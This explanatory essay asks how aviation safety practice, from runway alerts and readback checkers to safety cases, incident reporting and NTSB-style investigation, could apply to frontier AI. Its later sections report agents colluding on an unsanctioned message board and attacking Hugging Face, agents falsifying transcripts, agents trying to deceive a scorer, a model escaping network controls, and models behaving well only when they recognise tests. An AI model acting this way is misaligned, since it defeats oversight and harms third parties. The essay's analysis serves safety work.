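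Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a tool makes flying safer. If a group of airlines would normally expect two serious accidents in a decade, a tool that had no effect would still be followed by a decade with none about 14% of the time. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting a more common event, such as unstable approaches. For example, they could introduce the tool at some airlines a year before others and compare the rates, using the same definition of an unstable approach throughout. They would have to take the counts from flight recorders rather than voluntary reports, because a campaign to encourage reporting can increase the number of reports even while flying gets safer.

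## Using AI to assist crews, controllers and airport staff

Tools that act during operations need better timing and fewer errors than tools that search old records. A false alert about last month's landings wastes a quarter of an hour of an analyst's time, but a false alert just before touchdown may lead a pilot to abandon a good landing. A real warning that comes ten seconds late may be useless. As far as their makers' descriptions show, several of the tools that act during operations contain no machine learning.

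| Task | Example | Learns from data? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing controllers runway traffic | Surface Awareness Initiative | Apparently not | In daily use at about 100 US airports |
| Warning pilots of runway traffic | SURF-A | Apparently not | Flight trials done, approval pending |
| Checking pilots' readbacks | Readback Error Detection Assistant | Yes | Research prototype |
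| Planning traffic flows | SMART | Yes | In use at all 22 US en route centres |
| Guiding a landing by camera | Daedalean's landing system | Yes | Flight trials |
| Screening bags | Automated prohibited-item detection | Yes | In use for screening airport workers |

### Warning of runway conflicts

The number of the most serious runway incursions in the United States rose by 44% in 2025, although the total number of incursions fell slightly (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*).

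LaGuardia Airport in New York has a warning system called ASDE-X, which uses radar and radio sensors to track ground traffic and alerts the tower to likely collisions. It gave no alert on 22 March 2026, when a landing Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck crossing the runway. The collision killed both pilots and injured 39 other people, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) reports that the truck had no transponder, which would have transmitted its position. AviationPros' *This New Tech Could Help Prevent Future Runway Crashes* quotes NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, who blamed the missing alert on "the close proximity of vehicles merging and unmerging near the runway".

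A simpler safeguard, the red lights at the runway entrance that tell crossing traffic to stop, did work. They stayed on until about three seconds before the collision, according to PBS's *NTSB says firefighter heard stop stop before LaGuardia collision*. But the controller had cleared the truck to cross, so the lights contradicted the spoken clearance its crew had received.

The FAA is installing runway displays in more control towers through its Surface Awareness Initiative. The displays show positions that aircraft and vehicles broadcast by radio (ADS-B), so a truck that broadcast nothing would presumably not appear. Controllers decide how to respond to what they see. AirPro News' *FAA Activates 100th Surface Awareness Initiative System* (2026) reports the 100th of 220 planned installations.

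Honeywell's SURF-A (short for "surface alerts") warns the pilots directly. It uses GPS and ADS-B data to work out whether the aircraft will hit another on the runway, then gives a spoken and a written alert about 30 and 15 seconds before impact. The pilots decide whether to stop or climb away. Honeywell Aerospace mentions "advanced software analytics" but not machine learning, which isn't needed to compare positions and speeds. The company expected FAA certification on several Boeing aircraft to begin in the last quarter of 2026 and continue into 2027.

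In autumn 2025, a Boeing 757 with SURF-A re-created a near-collision during a test flight in Kansas City. In the original incident, at Austin, a FedEx aircraft had almost landed on a Southwest jet in fog. AviationPros reports that the software could have given the FedEx pilots an extra 28 seconds, in which an aircraft at a typical approach speed of 140 knots covers about two kilometres. The result is impressive, but one staged encounter can't show how often SURF-A would interrupt a safe landing.

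SURF-A might not have helped at LaGuardia. It relies on transponders, and the truck had none. The jet had also already landed when the truck's wheels were just entering the runway, so a warning could have come too late for the pilots to respond. *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Honeywell and Phoenix's aviation department plan to study the system with ground vehicles at three airports there. Equipping vehicles with transponders would solve the first problem, but a warning could still come too late.

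### Checking spoken readbacks

Pilots repeat the instructions they receive by radio, and controllers listen for mistakes. If a controller clears an aircraft to climb to 7,000 feet and the pilot reads back 8,000, someone has to notice the error before the aircraft reaches the wrong altitude. CORDIS's *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control* uses this example to explain the Readback Error Detection Assistant, which the HAAWAII project developed under SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme.

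A trained speech recogniser turns the controller's instruction and the pilot's readback into text. The software picks out the call sign, the type of instruction and the value in each, compares them, and alerts the controller if they differ. Combining the speech with radar data helps, because the radar shows which aircraft are nearby. The recognition rate for call signs spoken by controllers reached 97%. A missed error may let an aircraft climb into another's path, and a false alarm may lead the controller to repeat a correct instruction on a busy frequency.

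The published results differ widely. The project's official report on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, gives a detection rate of 82% and a false alarm rate of 67%. The CORDIS article, which describes laboratory tests by five Icelandic controllers, gives a detection rate over 80% and a false alarm rate below 20%. SESAR JU, the body that runs the programme, also mentions five controllers but gives a detection rate over 66% and a false alarm rate below 50%.

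The project counts false alarms as a share of all alarms, so a rate of 67% means that two alarms in three were wrong. As in the search for precursors in flight data, that share depends partly on how many real cases there are to find. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 readbacks are wrong. The numbers below are invented, but the first row is close to the official result, and the second is roughly what the project's developers have said would be acceptable:

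| Setting | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 32 | 8 | 64 | 67% |
| Strict | 20 | 20 | 2 | 9% |

The sensitive setting catches 12 more errors but adds 62 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of those 12 errors the controller would have missed without help.

If engineers tried the sensitive setting in a laboratory session where half of the 1,000 readbacks were wrong, it would catch 400 errors and raise about 33 false alarms, so only 8% of its alarms would be false. The software would be no better than before, and controllers who liked it in the laboratory could find that most of its alarms at work were false. This may be one reason the published figures disagree. A fair trial should include errors about as often as they occur on the radio, even though it would take much longer.

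False alarms lead people to ignore a system, and they also take up attention. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) surveyed 26 controllers about false short-term conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are getting too close. Nineteen controllers (73%) reported more workload, and ten (38%) reported reduced awareness of the situation. An alert that leaves controllers less aware of the traffic defeats its purpose, though the survey was small and the controllers were describing their own impressions.

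Developers could reduce nuisance alerts by ranking mistakes by the harm they could do. *SCOPE* (2026), which uses a language model to check readbacks, includes one case in which a pilot shortens the flight number CHH 7566 to "CHH 75" and another in which a pilot repeats the right radio frequency in a non-standard order. The shortened number could leave the controller unsure which aircraft had accepted the instruction, while the unusual order would probably do no harm. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) similarly treats an "ehm" before a correct readback as harmless. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) draws on licensed controllers' judgements of risk to weight each kind of error. All three are research, but their approach would also suit the Icelandic tool, because a wrong altitude justifies an interruption more than a missing "goodbye"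 does.

### Advising controllers on traffic

The FAA already uses an AI tool to plan air traffic across the country. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) takes in about 200 streams of data, including weather forecasts, airline schedules and controller staffing. It predicts where congestion will build up and recommends routes and departure times. Davis describes it in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* as predictive machine learning, not generative AI. The FAA began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that by 12 November it covered all 22 en route centres, which manage high-altitude traffic.

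SMART advises traffic managers, who plan the overall flow, while controllers still keep individual aircraft apart. Staff at a dedicated operations centre review its recommendations around the clock, and local facilities can reject them. "The machine never makes a decision," Phillip Buckendorf, head of the supplier Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026).

A bad recommendation is therefore unlikely to cause a collision directly. But if SMART wrongly predicted a thunderstorm's path, it might recommend sending 30 extra flights through an area with too few controllers. A reviewer who considered each route change separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

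The FAA says the Washington launch rerouted about 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The total is about 30 hours of flying, and the agency handles more than 44,000 flights a day. The average doesn't show how many of these routes traffic managers would have chosen without SMART. A better evaluation would compare similar days with and without SMART and measure controllers' workload as well as fuel.

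FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool, SMART, is meant to cut delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, and that its 12-year contract is worth nearly $876 million. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said SMART would reduce stress on controllers, and the airlines' trade association pointed to its potential to strengthen safety. The controllers' union, NATCA, said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so could not comment on its effect on the workforce. Duffy's claim would be easier to believe if controllers had helped to test the tool.

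Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of the Washington airports, objected to the FAA using his constituents "as guinea pigs". A conversation with the agency's head later eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*. Dave Riley, a retired controller, called the software "a step in the right direction" but doubted that it would do much about the shortage of thousands of certified controllers.

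### Guiding a landing by camera

Landing guidance from a neural network has not progressed as far. An undetected error in Daedalean's camera-based system, which was flown in Florida, could guide the pilot towards the wrong runway or the ground beside a runway.

The agenda for EASA's August 2025 AI conference (EASA, 2025) includes a Boeing study of an AI system for automatic taxiing and two SESAR projects, JARVIS and DARWIN. DARWIN is developing digital assistants to reduce workload.

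Honeywell's existing runway products, which warn pilots about problems such as a bad approach, are on more than 6,000 commercial aircraft, about a quarter of the world's fleet. The FAA has certified them, and Honeywell does not describe them as learning from data. Their long record supports the use of cockpit warnings in general, but it is not evidence for neural networks that read camera images.

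### Screening bags and people

Airport security has more use for learned image recognition, because nobody can write a fixed rule for what a knife looks like from every angle in a crowded bag. Holden, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Airport Security*, an FAA-funded guidebook, describe a typical system for checking the belongings of airport workers:

1. Software processes the picture from an X-ray or CT scanner.
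2. A neural network looks for suspicious shapes, and another technique separates them from the clutter.
3. A classifier trained on known prohibited items identifies guns, explosives and blades. The system can also flag objects that look unlike anything familiar.
4. Each object gets a confidence score, and a threshold determines which ones go to a person for review.

Some systems draw a box around the object or highlight the pixels that influenced their output, so the screener can see what to check. The screener then decides whether to search the bag.

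A missed item in baggage screening may be more dangerous than a missed readback error, because the controller hears every readback whether or not the software raises an alarm. If screeners review only the objects that score above the threshold, a knife with a low score could get through without anyone looking at it. A lower threshold would catch more knives but send more umbrellas and laptops for review. An airport buying such a system should ask for its detection and false alarm rates at the threshold it plans to use, preferably measured on bags like those it screens.

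Other systems monitor people. Facial recognition software compares camera images with a watch list and alerts the authorities to a match, so an error could lead officers to stop an innocent person or miss a wanted one. Punta Gorda Airport in Florida uses AI with its cameras and door controls to detect people who follow an authorised person through a secure door. Holden and colleagues report that it made detection much more accurate and reduced the need for round-the-clock staffing. Reduced staffing saves money but leaves fewer people to notice what the cameras miss.

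### What aviation professionals accept

EASA surveyed aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI, including speech recognition, automatic go-arounds (abandoned landings) and monitoring a pilot's body for signs of overload. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports 231 valid responses. The survey closed in January 2024, and EASA (2025) released the results on 4 September 2025.

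Two thirds of the respondents rejected at least one of the eight uses, but this does not mean that two thirds oppose AI in aviation. If each person had a 13% chance of rejecting each use, independently of the others, two thirds would reject at least one. The real rejection rates for each use were probably higher than 13%, because someone who dislikes one use is likely to dislike others.

The average score across comfort, trust and acceptance was 4.4 out of 7, just above the middle of the scale. Some of the individual results are more informative:

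- Assigning airlines to airport terminals scored highest, at 4.88. It was also a use with no direct link to safety.
- Automatic go-arounds scored 4.46, with acceptance lowest at 4.27. Respondents were unsure about letting a system take over during a difficult landing.
- Speech recognition scored 4.43. Trust was the weak point, at 4.11, because of doubts about whether recordings of a person's work would stay private.
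- A system that took over an air traffic controller's role scored lowest, with a comfort rating of 3.62. Respondents expected controllers to lose their skills and then be unable to recover manually if the technology failed.

Respondents also worried about AI's performance, unclear limits on where it should operate, threats to their jobs, and accountability for mistakes. At least 80% wanted regulation in each case where EASA asked about it.

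The sample probably over-represents people who are comfortable with AI. EASA recruited partly through its own AI community, respondents had to have some connection with AI, and 76% worked with it directly. A survey of ordinary line pilots and controllers might well produce lower scores.

Pilots' unions set a firmer limit on AI's role. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European and international pilots' associations accept that AI can help with decisions and safety oversight, but insist that it must support pilots rather than replace them and that humans must keep full control and accountability. Because unions have jobs to protect and suppliers have products to sell, neither group's safety claims can replace trial results.

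Experts interviewed in *America is grappling with an air traffic controller shortage. Can AI help?* (Eadicicco, 2025) also doubted that AI would replace controllers soon. Ross Sagun, a former pilot and controller, said that controllers listen for stress in a pilot's or colleague's voice, and it is unclear whether AI can detect it. The shortage still gives managers a reason to use new tools to cover for missing staff. If managers expect controllers to take over when a tool fails, they will have to schedule regular practice without it, which will use some of the staff time the tool was supposed to save.

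## Applying the methods to general-purpose AI

The runway network does one job, and its weights stay the same until someone submits a new version for approval. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can do many different jobs. An airline might use the same model to draft letters and, through software tools, to change files on its servers.

Aviation's methods rely on a bounded function, a stated operational design domain, a fixed product, records of how much people use it, and an authority that can refuse approval. A general-purpose model lacks the first two by design. The other three are missing mostly because nobody has supplied them, and companies and governments could do so.

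### Hazard analysis

A functional hazard assessment (FHA) starts by stating what the function does. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose model as a whole, but an airline can do it for one use of the model. If the model summarises maintenance reports, an engineer can ask what happens when a summary leaves out a cracked bracket, and rate the effect. Assessing individual uses still misses harms that aren't tied to a particular customer, such as a model acting outside its task during training.

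STPA, a method that looks for unsafe commands, requires only a description of who controls what. It can be used even if a model has no fixed function, because the company developing the model still has controllers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for "AI control", the practice of restricting and monitoring a model in case it works against its developers. The analysis produced a list of unsafe control actions and found causal factors that less structured methods may miss. This is modest evidence because the paper only re-examined one scenario on paper. But it also found that companies building the most capable ("frontier") models do not describe any structured method of finding hazards in detail, so even a rough STPA would probably be an improvement.

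Suppose a monitor raises an alert during a training run and an on-call engineer can pause the run, but pausing too late is unsafe. OpenAI can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company also proposes that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. If that deadline were ten minutes, the 35 seconds would be about 6% of the total delay, so engineers would gain much more by shortening the deadline than by stopping the output faster.

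A harder problem for STPA is that AI agents can create connections missing from the control diagram. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had shared an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. A diagram drawn from the design would show no line between any two agents. Unlike a hydraulic pump, these agents searched for connections that were not in the design. An analyst therefore has to treat every missing line as an assumption and have someone test it by trying to make the connection. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape their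 test environments and contact agents they should not be able to reach, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### Assurance levels

AI companies already use something like a design assurance level (DAL). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented routes to severe harm, and also needs safeguards during development.

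The resemblance between DALs and capability levels is fairly superficial. Engineers can assign a DAL before anyone has built the component, whereas a company assigns a capability level by testing a model that is at least partly built. The capability level also determines the protection around the model rather than the care taken in developing it, much as a chemical's toxicity determines what container it needs. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but has no equivalent of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour to check them against.

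The developer also decides whether its own model has reached a level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one such decision by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic did not need METR's agreement, whereas an applicant who disagreed with the FAA about a severity rating would have to settle the matter before getting approval.

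Assurance levels should transfer better to particular uses. A model could have a low level when it suggests which maintenance reports to read first, but it would need a high one if it had authority to release an aircraft for flight. The airline could also put a conventional monitor around the model, as on the runway. That works if engineers can define an unsafe output, such as releasing an aircraft with an open defect, but an unsafe output is much harder to define when the model produces a page of advice.

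### Safety cases

Safety cases are easier to adapt because their writers choose the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope in which it holds. It suggests that cases for current models could build on the arguments implicit in companies' safety policies. For a much more dangerous model, the developer would have to argue that the safeguards work, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe.

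*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) covers a simpler argument, that a model is unable to do serious harm through cyberattacks. This argument doesn't require the model to have a bounded function, because the inability holds in every use. It does require tests that bring out everything the model can do, and it no longer works once the model improves enough to do such harm. By August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had reached that point.

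Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work at the University of York, where AMLAS was developed, want to rethink how researchers build safety cases for frontier AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, their definition of a safety case includes deployment "in a given context". The context is the difficult part, because a developer sells a general-purpose model for uses the developer has never seen.

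One option is to make the safety argument about something smaller than the whole model, such as a single training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that "structured safety documentation should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants this documentation to reach the standard of a safety case eventually, but calls that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Eight days earlier, a model in training had got past network controls and gained limited internet access, which led OpenAI to halt work on its most capable models for 11 days.

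The guidelines ask developers to clean their training data, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and keep records that agents cannot alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply to reinforcement learning and not to deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could veto the run. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. No complete example seems to be public, so outsiders can't judge how good the safety cases are.

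A training run is a sensible subject for a safety case. It has a start date, known computers and a list of what the model may access, which together come close to an operational design domain (ODD). But the model's weights change throughout training, so the case would have to state when the developers will test the model again and which results would make them stop the run.

The bigger gap is in authority, because the managers with a veto work for the company that wants the model, although OpenAI's pauses suggest that its managers do sometimes stop work. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) also called, on OpenAI's behalf, for mandatory national requirements. In November the company proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve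 human control* (2026). That proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*, 2026).

For now, the closest equivalent to an outside assessor is a reviewer the company has invited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check,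 but argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to speed up AI development.

Collins Aerospace and the FAA have not published the error rate they agreed for the cruise-level network either, so secrecy alone doesn't make this approach weaker than aviation's. The difference is that the FAA could have refused to approve the network. In the meantime, liability might put some pressure on AI companies. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that current secrecy makes it hard to verify a company's claims or hold it liable for harm. They propose safety documentation for frontier AI, based on liability frameworks from aviation software, nuclear energy and other fields.

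### Incident reporting

In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington Dulles descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made a similar mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that accident. The FAA ran the first version in 1975, but pilots did not want to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the following year.

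NASA's analysts read each report of a mistake or near miss, call the reporter if they need to, and make the report anonymous before adding it to the database. When a hazard is urgent, they alert people who can fix it. The FAA's rules bar it from using the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The reporter also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it but will waive the penalty, provided the mistake was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and a few other conditions hold.

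Nothing similar exists for AI yet, although several systems do part of the job:

| System | Who supplies the reports | Near misses | Protection for the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Aviation staff, voluntarily | Yes | Confidentiality and limited immunity |
| AI Incident Database | The public, mostly from news stories | Only if they become public | Little, as most reports are already public |
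| OECD incident monitor | Software that scans the news | Only if they become public | Not needed |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers, normally within 15 days | A few kinds | Separate rules for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable models, without undue delay | Mostly no | Separate rules for whistleblowers |
| Proposed federal board (Markey bill) | Organisations and individuals, voluntarily | Yes, for cybersecurity | Anonymity |

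The two databases record what journalists notice, so they are a poor guide to what happens inside a laboratory. The legal duties cover events inside laboratories, but mainly serious ones. California's law includes one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An engineer who sees a milder version has no obvious place to report it. The Markey bill, described in ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, comes closest to ASRS but would not cover, for example, a model that gave dangerous medical advice.

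An AI version of ASRS would need a host that neither regulates the companies nor sells to them. The law would also have to protect reporters from their employers. Immunity from a regulator helps pilots, who fear losing their licences, but AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear being sacked or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Anonymity would be harder to protect too. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a misheard clearance once the airline's name is removed. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about an unusual training run might identify one team of twenty people. The host could publish summaries after a delay and combine similar events from different companies, though this would lose some of the detail that makes the reports useful.

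Calculating how often incidents happen also requires a measure of total activity. Airlines count flights and hours, so analysts can calculate a rate for any event they have counted completely. AI companies could count tasks or hours of agent activity, but there is no agreed unit. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July test. If the number was 30,000, 700 attackers would be about one in 43. But the attackers were working together, so it might be more accurate to count one failure than 700. The lower count makes the failure look rarer, although a single cause that affects 700 agents at once is more worrying than 700 unrelated mistakes.

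METR (2026) makes a start on describing severity by grading incidents on how far an agent knowingly went beyond its permitted scope and what it did to avoid detection. Both would be useful fields on a reporting form, although ASRS never needed the second for aircraft.

### Independent investigation

The Hugging Face attack led to an outside inquiry that can be compared with an air-accident investigation. Two of the three investigators worked for METR, and the third worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes its role in its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

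| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Why it happens | OpenAI agreed to it, 16 days after the attack ended | Congress requires it for every civil aviation accident in the US |
| Scope | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI | Probable cause, wherever the evidence leads |
| Access | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers | Wreckage, recorders, documents and witnesses, with subpoenas if necessary |
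| Independence | No fee, but about $400,000 of free computing credits | A public agency, to which companies lend technical experts |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The NTSB decides what its report concludes and publishes it |
| Power to order changes | None | None, but it issues public recommendations |

The agreed questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. An air-accident report with similar gaps would describe the crash in detail but give little help in preventing the next one. METR had earlier proposed a broader inquiry, which could take weeks or months, to look for the root cause in particular training runs, according to The Decoder.

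OpenAI cooperated well within those limits. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out the limitations of this set, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts covering most of the agents involved, which led them to revise their findings considerably. A less cooperative company could have stopped at 285. The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

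The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI to read much of them, and they found its judgement worse than that of human researchers. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered some of the agents under investigation. It is hard to see what else they could have done in six days, but a crash investigator would not normally rely on a system under investigation to analyse the evidence.

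The records were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the falsifications the investigators saw were small experiments, but they could not rule out others that were better hidden. Flight recorders are useful partly because the aircraft does not try to change the data. OpenAI later advised keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. This protects entries from later edits, but would not help if an agent falsified an entry before the system stored it.

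Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who depends on companies for invitations will feel this pressure, which is a good reason to give the job to a body that can investigate without being invited.

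Two campaigners quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body modelled on the NTSB, with the power to compel documents and testimony. Congress has at least two versions to consider. Senator Edward Markey's board would have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. It could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings. The ROOT CAUSE Act would put a board inside the government's cybersecurity agency, with no power to enforce rules or assign liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The NTSB also began inside a government department, and Congress made it independent in 1975 so it could criticise that department freely.

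Stronger powers would not guarantee that anyone acted on the results. The NTSB's final report on the January 2025 collision near Washington contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). In February 2026, the board complained in *Letter: ALERT Act Falls Short of Fully Implementing NTSB Recommendations in Midair Collision* that a bill in Congress would leave many of the recommendations undone. The AI inquiry was faster than the NTSB's, and its report came out 44 days after the attack ended.

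### Safety management inside companies

AI companies could now adopt all four parts of an aviation safety management system (SMS): a safety policy with a named executive accountable for it, a process for finding and reducing risks, checks that the measures work, and training and communication so that staff take part. An SMS doesn't require a product with a bounded function, because it is used to manage an organisation rather than to approve a product.

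OpenAI has parts of each. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it is released to the public, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee those decisions. Its September guidelines would make the managers of a training run responsible for the safety case and incident response, and would include this in their performance reviews. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

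The FAA requires airlines to have a safety management system (SMS), inspects it and can act against an airline that neglects it, so every competing airline bears a similar burden. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases, and Anews reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious companies don't lose ground to rivals. The argument is self-interested but right, because a voluntary SMS is most likely to fail when a competitor is about to release something better.

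An SMS can also appear to work while measuring the wrong things. A company might count how many alerts its staff closed on time, but not how many incidents produced no alert. It could estimate what share of violations its monitor misses by planting harmless ones and counting how many the monitor catches. If the monitor caught 45 out of 50, its detection rate for violations of that kind would be roughly 90%, though that rate might not apply to violations that an agent was trying to hide.

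### Objections

One objection is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. The July agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, and many looked for ways to deceive it, although OpenAI was not running such a check. This undermines the statistics of testing, which assume that behaviour in the test is like behaviour in service. Suppose a model misbehaves on a share *q* of real tasks, but recognises a share *r* of tests and behaves perfectly on those. The measured rate is then

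$$(1-r)\,q$$

If *q* is 1% and the model recognises nine tests in ten, developers will measure 0.1%. More tests of the same kind would not correct this underestimate.

Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. European authorities later added tests on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise use tests that resemble real work and keep monitoring models in service. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers would also track how often a model recognises a test and stop if the rate gets too high. These measures work for ordinary misconduct, which monitors can catch and developers can correct, but not for a model that waits for a rare chance to do something irreversible, because it may not misbehave in service before then.

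The second objection is that models gain abilities that nobody planned. Aircraft engineers know which functions they add, but developers may learn what a larger model can do only after training it. OpenAI wants to set common limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom. Unplanned abilities seem to rule out any method that identifies a model's hazards only once, before training, but they matter less for a particular deployment. A model that can read maintenance reports but has no access to the airline's network can't change the airline's files, whatever abilities it gains, as long as the barrier holds.

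Critics might also say that standards can't keep up with releases. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Aviation's own standard for machine learning has taken nearly seven years to write. At the faster pace, a standard that took seven years would miss more than 13 years of progress at the old rate. That is a strong argument against waiting for detailed technical standards, but a weak one against requiring a safety case, an incident report or an outside investigation, because none of those has to specify how the model works. Regulators can also make developers wait, as aircraft manufacturers must wait to fly passengers when certification rules are late.

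The hardest objection is that aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people, while an AI system that helped someone start a pandemic, or that escaped human control, might leave no opportunity to apply the lesson. A clean record provides little reassurance. If a developer had completed 100 frontier training runs without a catastrophe, the 3/*n* rule would support only the claim that the risk was below 3% per run, and even that assumes the next model is no more dangerous than the last.

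Aviation also learns from near misses, and FHA and STPA exist to find hazards before anyone dies. The Hugging Face attack was a near miss. Nobody was killed, and OpenAI changed how it isolates and monitors its models. This approach works for failures that begin small or leave traces, which probably include most of those that companies will meet. If the first occurrence of a failure is the catastrophe, investigators have nothing to work on beforehand, so the developer would have to make the whole argument before starting the run.
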